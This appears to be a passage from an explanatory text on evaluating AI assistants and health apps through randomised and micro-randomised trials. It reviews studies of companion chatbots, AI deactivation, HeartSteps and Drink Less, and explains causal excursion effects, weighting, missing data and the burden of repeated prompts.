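A neutral topic can have effects of its own. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to discuss either emotional matters or British politics with an AI every weekday for four weeks. At the end, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the emotional group than in the political group. This gap may exist because the political conversations helped, rather than because the emotional ones did harm. Compared with 1,506 people from the same pool who talked to the AI once and came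 back a month later, the emotional group was no worse and the political group was slightly better. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomise who joined which study.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a group with no AI. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations with an AI about personal dilemmas or had none. The AI agreed with some users, stayed neutral with others and challenged the rest. People with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with the neutral one. That difference isolates the effect of agreement, but it doesn't show whether either AI was better than none. The no-AI group completed only the first and last surveys, and the main results compare the agreeable AI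 with the neutral one.

### A waiting list, a simpler chatbot and no control

Flourish is a well-being app built around a chatbot that suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting a friend. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave it to a random half of 486 students at three American colleges and put the others on a waiting list. Over six weeks, students with the app gained slightly on positive mood, belonging and resilience relative to the waiting list, and their loneliness fell slightly more. The trial found no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The analysis was by intention to treat, and only 43% of the students with the app used it the recommended two days a week throughout.

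Without a control group, a trial can miss a real benefit as well as report a false one. This trial would have missed some of the app's benefit. Mindfulness stayed level among students with the app, which on its own looks like no effect, but it fell among those on the waiting list as the term went on.

In a trial with a waiting list, everyone knows who has the app. Students who had it may have felt supported simply because they were using something, or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and Cachia and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Two of the six authors work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The result doesn't contradict the British trial, where the control was a chatbot that talked about hobbies. Both Flourish and GPT-4o's advice might show more benefit against a waiting list than against that chatbot.

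*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test by comparing a nutrition chatbot with simpler versions of itself. Every participant kept a food diary and received automatic summaries of it. One group got only the summaries, a second got the same messages reworded by a language model, and a third got the rewording plus counselling from a model trained on supportive replies to dietary struggles. The study followed 81 people for seven weeks and found no consistent benefit for diet, mood or engagement. One of 18 dietary comparisons reached statistical significance, about what chance alone would produce. Yet in a preliminary test, raters had preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time.

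That gap between pleasing text and changed behaviour is the useful lesson, but the trial doesn't show that the language model added nothing. With about 27 people in a group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of at least around three-quarters of a standard deviation, far larger than any effect Flourish achieved. The trial also doesn't show that diet chatbots are useless, since the control group had one. The counselling came from a small model that is now well out of date.

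*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks. The study had no control condition, so it could measure only how users changed over that time. Average sleep quality rose from 4.4 to 5.0 out of 10 and life satisfaction from 5.0 to 5.5, and users also left home more often and were happier with their relationships. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes Ash, a third received a stipend from it, and the fourth discloses compensation or funding from it.

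The paper acknowledges that regression to the mean or natural recovery could explain the improvement, and the study included only people who were still answering questions in week four. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a controlled study of a different chatbot, found that a month after a single session, distress had fallen by 9.8 points among people who used the chatbot and by 7.3 points in the control group. Without a control group, the chatbot's effect would have looked almost four times as large as the 2.5-point difference between the groups. Natural recovery may be faster after a breakup than among Ash's users, so the same ratio can't be assumed for Ash, but an unknown part of the improvement among Ash's users would also have happened without it.

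Van Swearingen and colleagues also found that people who used Ash on more days improved more, and they suggest encouraging users to return regularly. But the number of days accounted for only about 1% of the variation in outcomes. This association is also the same kind of evidence as the improvement among people who followed GPT-4o's advice, which was just as large when the advice was about hobbies.

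### Taking the assistant away

People who already use AI daily can't join a trial of starting to use it, but researchers can pay them to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. The difference was still there two weeks after the break ended. The researchers found no effect on mood or general well-being.

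This trial measures something different from a trial of new users. Someone who gives up an assistant after two years may have lost the habit of asking colleagues for help, or may enjoy the novelty of a break, so the result may not match what would have happened had they never started. Everyone in the trial was also willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably excluded the people who rely on AI most.

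About 14% of the two-week group did not finish, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for this and got similar results, though reweighting can correct only for differences the researchers recorded. Of the two-week participants who finished, 81% abstained completely, so the effect of full abstinence may be somewhat larger than the intention-to-treat figure.

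Even the longer of these trials last only weeks. Chen and colleagues kept following their patients for some months and found that the increase in testing persisted, at 1.6 points, while the fall in prescriptions faded. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) follows Character.AI users for about a year and links sustained companionship with lower well-being. But its participants chose how much to use the service, and only 37% of them completed the second survey. So far, studies with longer follow-up tend to have weaker comparisons.

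### People who choose the assistant

Random assignment makes groups comparable, but it also brings in people who would not otherwise have used the assistant. Participants in the GPT-4o trial discussed a problem because a study paid them to. Someone who chooses to ask ChatGPT about leaving a job may have a more urgent problem or nobody else to ask. The assistant might help such a person more, because they need it, or less, if they would have worked things out anyway. In the example of the six invented users, the $10 average from a randomised trial would be wrong both for those who would switch the prompts on and for those who wouldn't.

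One remedy is to ask people what they want and then assign them at random, whatever they answer. Users who wanted the prompts would save $180 on average with or without them, while users who didn't would save $60 with them and $40 without. The difference between such groups can be large in practice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people rated an AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for the AI.

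Asking has a drawback, because people who state a preference and don't get it may be disappointed, and their disappointment becomes part of the measured effect. A two-stage design can avoid the question. It first assigns people at random to a group that chooses or a group that doesn't, and then, within the second group, assigns the prompts at random. With the six users' proportions, the results would be:

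| Group | Average saved |
|---|---|
| Free to choose, took the prompts (half of the group) | $180 |
| Free to choose, declined them (the other half) | $40 |
| No choice, assigned prompts | $120 |
| No choice, assigned no prompts | $110 |

Half of the people assigned prompts would have chosen them. The first row shows that this half saves $180, so the other half must save $60 for the average to be $120. People who decline prompts save $40 without them, so prompts would increase their savings by $20. By the same reasoning, people who would choose prompts would save $180 without them, so the effect for them is zero. In their drug example, Mueller and Pearl had to assume that the free choosers resembled the people in the trial. Here the first random assignment makes the two groups similar on average.

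The arithmetic still assumes that choosing has no effect of its own. If people try harder with an assistant they picked themselves, the $180 is too high for someone who would have picked the prompts but was assigned them at random, and both estimated effects will be wrong. The design also needs many participants when few people want the assistant. If only one user in ten would switch the prompts on, any chance error in the average for people assigned no prompts becomes ten times as large in the estimate for those users.

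## The effect of a prompt at a given moment: micro-randomised trials

A micro-randomised trial (MRT) randomises each participant again at every decision point, either to get a prompt or to get none. It works like the nightly coin flips of an N-of-1 trial, but it pools the results of many people. A developer deciding when the budgeting assistant should prompt can use an MRT to test whether prompts have more effect at 10 p.m. than at 1 a.m., or whether users have stopped noticing them by the third week. A trial that gives half its users the assistant for a month can only show whether having it helped.

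### The parts of a just-in-time intervention

Researchers developed the MRT to improve just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs). Qian, Walton and colleagues (2022), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, describe the parts of a JITAI. It has decision points, such as each late-night visit to a checkout, as well as proximal and distal outcomes. It also needs a way to choose what to do at each decision point:

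| Part | Meaning | Budgeting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Options | What the system can do at that moment | Show the savings goal, or stay silent |
| Tailoring variables | Facts that determine which option it takes | The hour, the size of the basket, the user's mood |
| Decision rule | The link from those facts to an option | If the basket is over $50, prompt; otherwise stay silent |

In the examples below, the proximal outcome is whether the user puts off the purchase for at least 30 minutes.

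The decision rule is the hardest part to guess. Late at night, a user may most need a prompt or may be too tired to care about one. Prompting at every opportunity is risky because people stop noticing a signal they see often (habituation), and some get annoyed and abandon the app. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend sending the fewest prompts that achieve the desired effect, at the moments when they are most likely to work.

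### How the trial runs

Their main example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. The researchers first considered a decision point for every minute of the waking day, but earlier data on people with jobs showed that step counts varied most around the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner. A suggestion could make the most difference at those times, so they chose five decision points a day, and each participant set the exact times.

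At each decision point, the app checked whether the participant was available, meaning that either sending a suggestion or sending nothing would be acceptable. It sent nothing if the phone's sensors indicated that the participant might be driving, was walking or had just finished a walk. Participants could also pause suggestions for up to eight hours.

If the participant was available, the app randomly suggested a walk of a few minutes (probability 0.3), suggested a brief movement such as stretching (an "anti-sedentary" suggestion, probability 0.3), or sent nothing (probability 0.4). The researchers chose these probabilities to limit the burden on participants. They wanted people to see about two suggestions a day, but in a pilot roughly one a day went unseen because the phone was in a bag or coat pocket, so they raised the average number sent to three. The trial therefore measures the effect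 of sending a suggestion, whether or not the participant reads it.

A wristband then counted the participant's steps for 30 minutes. The researchers thought that people might not have time to act within 5 or even 15 minutes, and that ordinary variation in walking over an hour would hide the effect of a two-minute activity. Each person had five decision points a day for 42 days, or 210 in total.

The random draws make moments with a suggestion comparable, on average, to moments without one. In a trial of the budgeting assistant, a careful saver such as Ana would also have some nights with a suggestion and some without, so Ana's thrift would affect both sides of the comparison.

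### What the trial estimates

Suppose the budgeting assistant prompts with probability 0.5 at each available late-night checkout, and the trial includes 1,000 such checkouts. Users put off the purchase at 150 of the 500 prompted checkouts (30%) and at 100 of the 500 unprompted ones (20%), so the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. If the checkouts are independent of one another, the margin of error is about 5 points.

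Statisticians call this quantity the causal excursion effect. For decision point t, let Aₜ be 1 if the assistant prompts and 0 if it stays silent, let Yₜ₊₁ be the proximal outcome that follows, and let Iₜ be 1 if the user is available. Āₜ₋₁ stands for the whole sequence of earlier prompts and silences, and Sₜ for any feature recorded before the draw, such as the hour. The effect is then

β(t, s) = E[ Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s ]

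The effect is the difference between the average outcome if the assistant prompts now and the average outcome if it stays silent now, among users who are available at this moment and have feature s. Their earlier prompts remain as the trial assigned them. Each option is a brief departure, or excursion, from the trial's random schedule. Leaving out Sₜ gives the average effect over all available users. Averaging this over decision points, with more weight on those when more users are available, gives a single figure such as the 10 points above.

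Carryover is less of a problem here than in an N-of-1 trial. If last night's prompt still affects a user tonight, it affects moments with and without a prompt equally on average, because tonight's prompt was randomised independently of last night's. Earlier prompts still matter for interpreting the result, because the 10 points are the effect of a prompt on people who have already been getting prompts at half of their available checkouts.

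The condition Iₜ = 1 also affects the estimate. If some users find the prompts irritating and pause them, they contribute fewer moments, and the average increasingly reflects users who don't mind being prompted.

For a yes/no outcome, researchers often report the outcome rate with the intervention divided by the rate without it. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) defines the effect as the logarithm of this ratio. In the example, the ratio is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, so a prompt makes putting off the purchase 50% more likely. This is the same result as the 10-point difference, although it sounds more impressive.

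### Weighted and centred least squares

Subtracting one percentage from the other works because the assistant always prompted with the same probability. Suppose instead that it prompted with probability 0.8 when the basket was over $100 and 0.2 otherwise, and that people with large baskets are less willing to delay the purchase.

| | Put off when prompted | Put off when silent |
|---|---|---|
| Large baskets (500 moments) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
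| Small baskets (500 moments) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All moments | 120 of 500 (24%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

The prompt adds 10 points for both kinds of basket, but it looks slightly harmful in the bottom row because most of the prompts went to the harder cases.

Weighted and centred least squares, the usual estimator for these trials, corrects this. It weights each moment by a reference probability divided by the actual probability of what the assistant did. With a reference probability of 0.5, a prompt for a large basket gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and a prompt for a small one gets 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The 400 prompts for large baskets then count as 250, and so do the 100 for small ones. Weighting the silent moments in the same way gives averages of 30% and 20%, which recovers the 10-point difference. The software has to store the probability at every draw for this calculation.

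The method then fits a regression of this form:

outcome ≈ forecast from the user's history + (Aₜ − reference probability) × effect

Centring means subtracting the reference probability. With a reference of 0.5, a prompt counts as +0.5 and silence as −0.5, so after weighting, this term averages zero in every situation and is unrelated to anything in the forecast. A poor forecast therefore makes the estimated effect noisier but doesn't push it up or down. This helps because nobody can write a correct forecast from a history like a HeartSteps participant's, which includes hundreds of variables by the later decision points. The part of the equation that describes the effect must still be correct. When the probability of a prompt never changes, the weights all equal one and centring doesn't change the estimated effect.

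A good forecast still makes the estimate more precise. In a simulation based on HeartSteps, adding the number of steps in the half-hour before each decision point cut the estimate's typical error from 0.074 to 0.067, about the same improvement as collecting a fifth more data.

Ordinary methods for repeated measurements, such as multilevel models, can give biased estimates when applied to a micro-randomised trial. In their *Supplementary Material for The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, Qian and colleagues trace the problem to variables that earlier prompts or outcomes could have affected. Suppose a model of nightly spending includes the previous night's spending, and a user spends far more on Monday than the model can explain. The unexplained spending is part of Monday's error, but it is also part of Tuesday's "spending last night" variable. This violates the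 multilevel model's assumption that Monday's error is unrelated to Tuesday's variables. The resulting bias can extend to the estimated effect of the prompt, and a larger sample doesn't remove it.

Weighted and centred least squares avoids this by treating each moment separately when estimating the effect. It allows for the similarity between one person's moments only when calculating the margin of error. A multilevel model also avoids the problem if it leaves out such variables, if participants are always available and if the probability of a prompt is constant.

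### Differences between moments, and how much data they need

To find out whether the effect depends on the hour, the developer can split the same 1,000 checkouts at midnight:

| | Put off when prompted | Put off when silent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before midnight (500 moments) | 90 of 250 (36%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 16 points |
| After midnight (500 moments) | 60 of 250 (24%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 4 points |

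In the regression, the effect becomes β₀ + β₁ × (after midnight), with β₀ = 16 and β₁ = −12. The margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 11 points, twice the margin on the overall effect. Halving that margin would take four times as many moments, so a trial just large enough to detect an average effect will miss most differences between situations. A developer who tests the hour, the weather, the day of the week and the size of the basket will also probably find one difference that is due to chance.

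Mood can be analysed the same way if the assistant asks about it before the draw, because the prompt may change any answer given afterwards. Since the trial doesn't randomise hours or moods, the table shows when prompts work better but not why. For example, people who shop after midnight may differ in other ways from people who shop earlier. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants a rule for when to prompt.

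If the moments are independent, the typical error of the estimated effect is roughly

σ ÷ √(M × p × (1 − p))

where M is the number of available moments, p the probability of a prompt, and σ the variation in the outcome that the forecast leaves unexplained. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. A trial that prompts only 10% of the time, to spare its users, needs 2.8 times as many moments for the same precision. At p = 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes almost 600 available moments, which 20 users with 30 checkouts each could supply. A rise from 20% to 25% takes about 2,200. These figures also assume that prompts affect everyone equally. If they don't, more nights from the same 20 users can't make up for having only 20 users.

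*Sample size calculations for micro-randomized trials in mHealth* covers trials that compare one kind of prompt with no prompt, and Lin and Qian extend the calculation to several kinds. But developers may not know in advance how often a decision point will arise. The protocol *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* addresses this problem for Wysa for Chronic Pain, an app for middle-aged and older adults. It starts with a four-week trial of the app with and without the adaptive interventions, partly to count how often the conditions for each one occur, and uses the results to set the randomisation probabilities for a 12-week micro-randomised trial.

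### What HeartSteps found

HeartSteps ran for six weeks with 44 adults, and the analysis covers 37 of them. After silence, participants took an average of 253 steps in the next 30 minutes. The estimated effects of a suggestion were:

| Suggestion | Extra steps, whole study | Extra steps, start of study |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 35 (14%) | 167 (66%) |
| Walking | 59 (24%) | 271 (107%) |
| Anti-sedentary | No detectable effect | |

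The 14% average is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 31%. The result for walking suggestions is more certain. Anti-sedentary suggestions may have seemed to fail only because the researchers measured steps, which don't capture stretching at a desk.

The decline over time is the most important result for anyone designing a JITAI. Qian and colleagues estimate that the effect of a suggestion fell from 66% on the first day to 16% midway through the study. In their equation, it reaches zero around day 29 and is negative after that. A more flexible curve gave similar results, so the decline doesn't seem to come from fitting a straight line, but 37 people are too few to establish whether the late suggestions discouraged walking. The British guide *Micro-randomised trial* calculates that three suggestions a day initially added about 500 steps, and mentions habituation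 as a possible reason for the decline. The novelty of the app may also have worn off. A developer who saw only the 14% average would underrate the suggestions in the first week and overrate them in the last.

Walking suggestions also seemed to work better when participants were at home or at work than elsewhere. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.049) and came from an exploratory analysis. The researchers treated such results as ideas to test. In a second MRT, an algorithm took location into account and sent fewer suggestions to people whose response was fading.

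### Smoking and therapy training

*Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that gave 38 smokers a chest strap, wrist sensors and a phone app for the two weeks around their quit date. The app was meant to detect stress and smoking as they happened, then randomly send or withhold a short mindfulness exercise or a motivational message. Participants rated their mood, cravings and confidence shortly afterwards.

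The sensors almost never detected the moments of interest, high stress and smoking. Only 6 completed questionnaires followed detected high stress and 5 followed detected smoking, so the researchers left these out and analysed moments that the sensors had classed as calm or smoke-free. They also included only the 16 people who wore the sensors on at least 8 of the 14 days and completed at least 60% of the exercises. They compared nine outcomes in three periods, and only one of the 27 comparisons reached their threshold for significance. That was negative mood in the final week, which averaged 1.98 out of 5 after a message and 2.07 without one. If the messages did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three.

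The researchers suggest that messages might help more at stressful moments, or in a third week. The trial can't show whether they do, and it provides little evidence on whether messages help people when they are struggling, which is the purpose of a JITAI. At the end of treatment, 13 of the 38 participants had stopped smoking, but everyone had also received counselling and nicotine replacement, and the trial had no group without them.

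An MRT can randomise how software responds when someone chooses to use it, as well as unprompted messages. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, did this with 25 psychotherapy students who practised by talking to AI-simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities, which differed in whether the student got AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said.

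Students rated how much they learned from AI feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks at 5.90 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for general reflection without feedback (confidence interval for the difference 0.29 to 2.29). Yet in the session after the activity they rated highest, students made less use of strong questions, one of four skills that the researchers scored automatically. Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying techniques that the scoring didn't cover. The drop could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested several skills. Still, the drop is a reason not to treat the ratings as evidence of skill, especially as students gave ratings after only 91 of the 171 sessions.

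This trial also shows that an MRT can randomise each person only a few times when users decide how often to take part. The median student was randomised 7 times in five weeks, against up to 210 times for a HeartSteps participant. A software fault hid some of the general-reflection exercises, so the researchers counted those sessions as unavailable, though they also ran the analysis with them included. Excluding them does no harm if the fault occurred at random, but availability should depend only on what was true before randomisation.

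### The evidence on physical activity

JITAIs for physical activity have been tested more than most. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies with 6,939 participants. Seven were MRTs, of which four found a positive effect and three found none.

Among 108 patients in cardiac rehabilitation, text messages sent early in the programme raised steps in the next hour by 10% for people with Apple Watches and 17% for people with Fitbits. Among 287 adults with high blood pressure, notifications had no significant effect overall, though less active participants walked 4% more. In a trial with 23 people who had undergone weight-loss surgery, participants were walking 1,866 more steps a day at the end than before they began, but the randomised comparison found no significant effect of sending them a suggestion. Other parts of the programme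 may have helped, and people recovering from surgery would probably walk more anyway. With so few participants, the trial could also have missed a modest effect.

Conventional trials can test a whole JITAI against an alternative. Four of those in the review reported enough step data to combine, and the average gain was 534 steps a day, with a confidence interval from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. Chance doesn't explain most of the variation between the four results, but the choice of control condition may explain part of it. The largest gain, 1,327 steps a day, came from a 39-person trial whose control group watched an educational video. In the one trial that compared a JITAI with a simple step-counting app, the JITAI group walked 202 fewer steps a day, though the difference wasn't significant.

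Yang and colleagues rated only 3 of the 18 conventional trials as having a low risk of bias. They couldn't rate the MRTs the same way because there is no standard tool for it yet. On this evidence, a well-timed suggestion can get some people to walk more in the next half-hour or hour. There is much less reason to believe that an app that adapts its timing works better than a simpler one, and a health service would need that comparison before paying for the extra complexity.

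### Missing answers

A wristband can count steps automatically, but many trials depend on people answering questions several times a day. In the stop-smoking app that Zhang and colleagues use as their example, 99 participants supplied 3,860 randomised moments, and the outcome was missing for 35% of those moments. People answered less often in the last two hours of each study day, and heavier smokers answered more often than lighter ones. Most researchers drop the incomplete moments, which biases the result if messages work differently late in the day or on lighter smokers.

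The bias can be large when the prompt itself affects who answers. Suppose the budgeting assistant's prompts do nothing, so users put off 20% of purchases with or without one, and the trial relies on asking them. Everyone answers when there was no prompt. After a prompt, everyone who put off the purchase answers, but 40% of those who bought are too embarrassed to reply. With 500 purchase decisions of each kind, users report putting off 100 of 500 purchases without a prompt (20%) and 100 of 340 after one (29%). The prompts therefore appear to raise the rate by 9 percentage points. Using card records instead of users' replies would avoid the problem.

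Missing values in the other variables are easier to handle. If the forecast uses income and some people won't state theirs, the researchers can fill in a constant and add a marker for "not stated". This method is unreliable in observational studies, but in a randomised trial it should leave the estimate of the average effect unbiased, because the random assignment did not depend on who stated their income. Zhang and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to MRTs, at least for facts recorded at the start.

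They recommend treating a missing answer for a tailoring variable as its own category. If users often ignore the question about mood, the finished assistant will need a rule for deciding without an answer. Someone who ignores the question may also be too busy to read a prompt. Statistical methods that fill in the likely mood would hide that information, and the assistant probably couldn't apply them in real time.

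Long trials make the problem worse, and people who keep answering for a year are unlikely to be typical users. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used data from only ten participants in HeartSteps II, a year-long MRT. They were selected partly because less than 40% of their key data was missing.

### Where the design stops working

The causal excursion effect is the effect of one more prompt under the trial's own schedule. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule that intervenes every other day with one that intervenes four times a day. People on the busier schedule may have stopped paying attention, so a further prompt could have almost no effect. The budgeting trial's 10 points therefore don't show what would happen if the assistant prompted at every checkout, which would double the number of prompts. The effect indicates whether prompting somewhat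 more or less often in a given situation would improve the proximal outcome. As Lin and Qian point out, it doesn't compare always intervening with never intervening. Judging a very different policy from the same records requires other methods and further assumptions.

A developer can respond by changing the rule a little and measuring again. Qian and colleagues suggest running small MRTs permanently inside a live product, much as a graduate admissions test includes experimental questions to help design later exams. The developer could then detect that a prompt has stopped working while people are still receiving it.

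The design also needs quick outcomes and frequent decisions. *MCMTC*, a framework for choosing between trial designs, recommends MRTs for questions about brief interventions and their effects within hours. For the effects of weeks or months of support, it recommends trials that randomise people only a few times and follow them for longer. An MRT can't measure a year's savings at each checkout. Like an N-of-1 trial, it also doesn't suit one-off decisions such as whether to resign.

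Randomising silence can also be wrong. Suppose the assistant detects that a user is about to send the rent money to a known fraudster. If a warning would take a second to read and probably stop the payment, withholding it on a coin flip would be indefensible. The developer should exclude such moments from randomisation and always warn, just as HeartSteps never sent prompts when someone might be driving. The trial then cannot estimate the warning's effect at those moments, which may be the ones where it matters most. Researchers can still randomise between two reasonable warnings, but that shows only which works better, not how much either improves on silence.

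Withholding a warning is easier to defend when the danger is moderate and nobody knows whether the warning helps, or when false alarms are frequent enough to do harm. Researchers can also vary the probability of a warning with the risk, for example by warning 90% of the time at the more dangerous moments and 50% at the others. The weights correct for the unequal probabilities, but each of the more dangerous moments then yields only about a third as much information as each of the others, and there are usually fewer of them.

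## Delayed effects and the burden of repeated prompts

A prompt can show a benefit in a micro-randomised trial and still leave the user no better off at the end of the year. The user may buy the shoes the next morning, gradually stop noticing the prompts, or switch the assistant off and miss the prompt that would have mattered most.

### Postponement, habituation and annoyance

Measuring for longer is enough to detect some kinds of postponement. Drink Less, a free British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, sends a daily reminder to fill in a drinks diary. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports a 30-day trial of these reminders with 350 new users. At 8 p.m. each day, the app sent the usual message with probability 0.3, a newly written one with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. Users opened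 the app within the hour on 12.6% of evenings with a message and 3.6% of evenings without one, a 3.5-fold increase after adjustment. Within 24 hours, the figures were 34.7% and 28.0%, a 1.3-fold increase. The gain shrank from 9.0 percentage points to 6.7, so about a quarter of the extra visits in the first hour seem to be visits that users would have made within 24 hours anyway.

Interrupting someone's scrolling can stop it only briefly. In *Can't Stop* (2026), a seven-day study of ways to stop people watching short videos, 13.7% of consecutive sessions resumed within five minutes. A measure of how quickly people stop would count those interruptions as successes. Some participants may only have been answering a message, or trying to earn more from the study, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people return that quickly when nothing has interrupted them.

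Evidence on habituation is mixed. The HeartSteps walking suggestions seemed to lose all their effect within about a month. In the Drink Less trial, the 3.5-fold ratio shrank by an estimated 0.7% a day, but the confidence interval runs from a 2.5% daily fall to a 1.2% daily rise. Over a month, that could mean anything from a halving of the ratio to a rise of more than 40%.

Online platforms have run longer experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes several, collected after a workshop with people from 15 platforms. Pinterest tested badges in its app for over a year and found that they raised daily use by 7% at first, but the increase settled at 2.5%. Annoyance can also take a long time to appear. When the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months. People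 didn't ask for the advertisements, so they may tire of them faster than of a savings goal they set themselves.

According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, Facebook predicts how likely each user is to turn push notifications off, using signals such as how many notifications of the same type the user has clicked. But a user who is likely to turn them off may do so whatever Facebook sends next. Meta (2022) describes a similar difficulty at Instagram, which wanted to send fewer notifications to very active users. Some of those users would visit anyway, while others are active because of the notifications, and Instagram can't tell them apart from their activity alone.

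A prompt can also change how the software behaves. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed a random group of users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these clips higher than it normally would. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the clips stopped. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommendation algorithm learned from users' reactions that they liked celebrity videos and served them more. An assistant that learns from responses to its own prompts could have a similar problem, and a trial that ended with the last prompt would miss the later effects.

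### The effect of one prompt on the final outcome

Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, defines a quantity that includes these delayed effects and that researchers can estimate from an ordinary micro-randomised trial. Let Y be one number per person, measured at the end, such as a year's savings. For decision point t, the distal causal excursion effect is

τ(t) = E[ Y(prompt at t if available) − Y(silence at t) ]

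At every decision point other than t, the assistant follows the trial's random schedule. The proximal effect compares the same two choices but covers only the first half hour, so it excludes any effect of the prompt on later checkouts. The distal effect includes these later effects, whether the prompt starts a habit, makes the next prompt less welcome, or delays a purchase until morning.

The identification formula, which turns this definition into something a trial can measure, says in words:

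distal effect = share of people available at t × average difference in final outcome between available people who got the prompt and available people with the same history who didn't

If the probability of a prompt never changes, users can be compared without matching them on history. Suppose 80% of users are available at their tenth checkout. Among them, average savings at the end of the year are $1,010 for those who get a prompt at that checkout and $1,005 for those who don't. The distal effect of the tenth prompt is 0.8 × $5 = $4. This calculation is valid only if one user's prompts don't affect another user's savings. Every available user must also have some chance of getting a prompt and some chance of not getting one, and those chances must depend only on recorded history, but the trial's design guarantees both conditions.

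The distal effect averages over everyone, while the proximal effect covers only available people. People who are unavailable at t contribute zero because the assistant would stay silent either way. The distal effect also includes a prompt's effect on whether a person is available later.

Suppose one badly worded prompt adds $1 to the average user's savings but leads 5% of users to turn prompts off for good. If the assistant would have sent a prompt worth $1 at half of the 60 remaining checkouts, each of those users loses $30. Averaged across all users, the loss is 5% of $30, or $1.50, so the prompt's net effect on the year's savings is −$0.50 per user. A proximal analysis would count the $1 gain and then exclude the users who had turned prompts off.

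The drawback is lower precision. A person with 200 decision points provides up to 200 proximal outcomes but only one distal outcome. Adding decision points does little to reduce the noise in a year's savings, so the trial needs more people.

### When one more prompt does harm

Qian also gives a formula for the burden of repeated prompts. With invented numbers, suppose each prompt adds $1.00 to a user's savings, but each pair of prompts at consecutive checkouts costs $0.80, because the user pays less attention to the second. If the assistant prompts at random with probability p, an extra prompt forms a costly pair with the checkout before it with probability p, and with the checkout after it with probability p. Its effect on final savings is therefore

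1.00 − 0.80p − 0.80p = 1.00 − 1.6p

A trial that measures only the immediate response includes the inattention caused by the previous prompt but misses the inattention that the current prompt causes at the next checkout. Its estimate of the effect is therefore 1.00 − 0.8p.

| Prompting rate | Immediate effect of a prompt | Effect of one more prompt on final savings | Gain per checkout compared with never prompting |
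|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.84 | $0.68 | $0.17 |
| 0.5 | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| 0.8 | $0.36 | −$0.28 | $0.29 |

At a rate of 0.8, a prompt brings in 36 cents immediately but on average takes 64 cents off the next checkout, so one more prompt loses 28 cents. Prompting at that rate is still much better than never prompting, by 29 cents per checkout. The last column gives this gain for each rate, calculated as p × $1.00 − p² × $0.80. The −$0.28 is therefore a reason to prompt a little less often, but not to remove the prompts altogether.

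In this example, the best rate for random prompting is 0.625, which gains 31 cents per checkout. Prompting at every other checkout gains 50 cents because no two prompts are consecutive. The spacing matters more than the rate, and a developer who adjusted only the rate would never discover this. Real annoyance probably lasts longer than one checkout, so prompts would need to be further apart.

The effect depends on the schedule, so trials of this prompt at rates of 0.2 and 0.8 will correctly find distal effects with opposite signs.

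### Early suggestions in HeartSteps

Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, using average daily steps in the sixth and last week as a rough measure of habit. The estimated effect of one activity suggestion, averaged over the first five weeks, was 69 more steps a day in that last week (95% confidence interval −107 to 245). The data came from only 37 people, and a trial would need roughly 500 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

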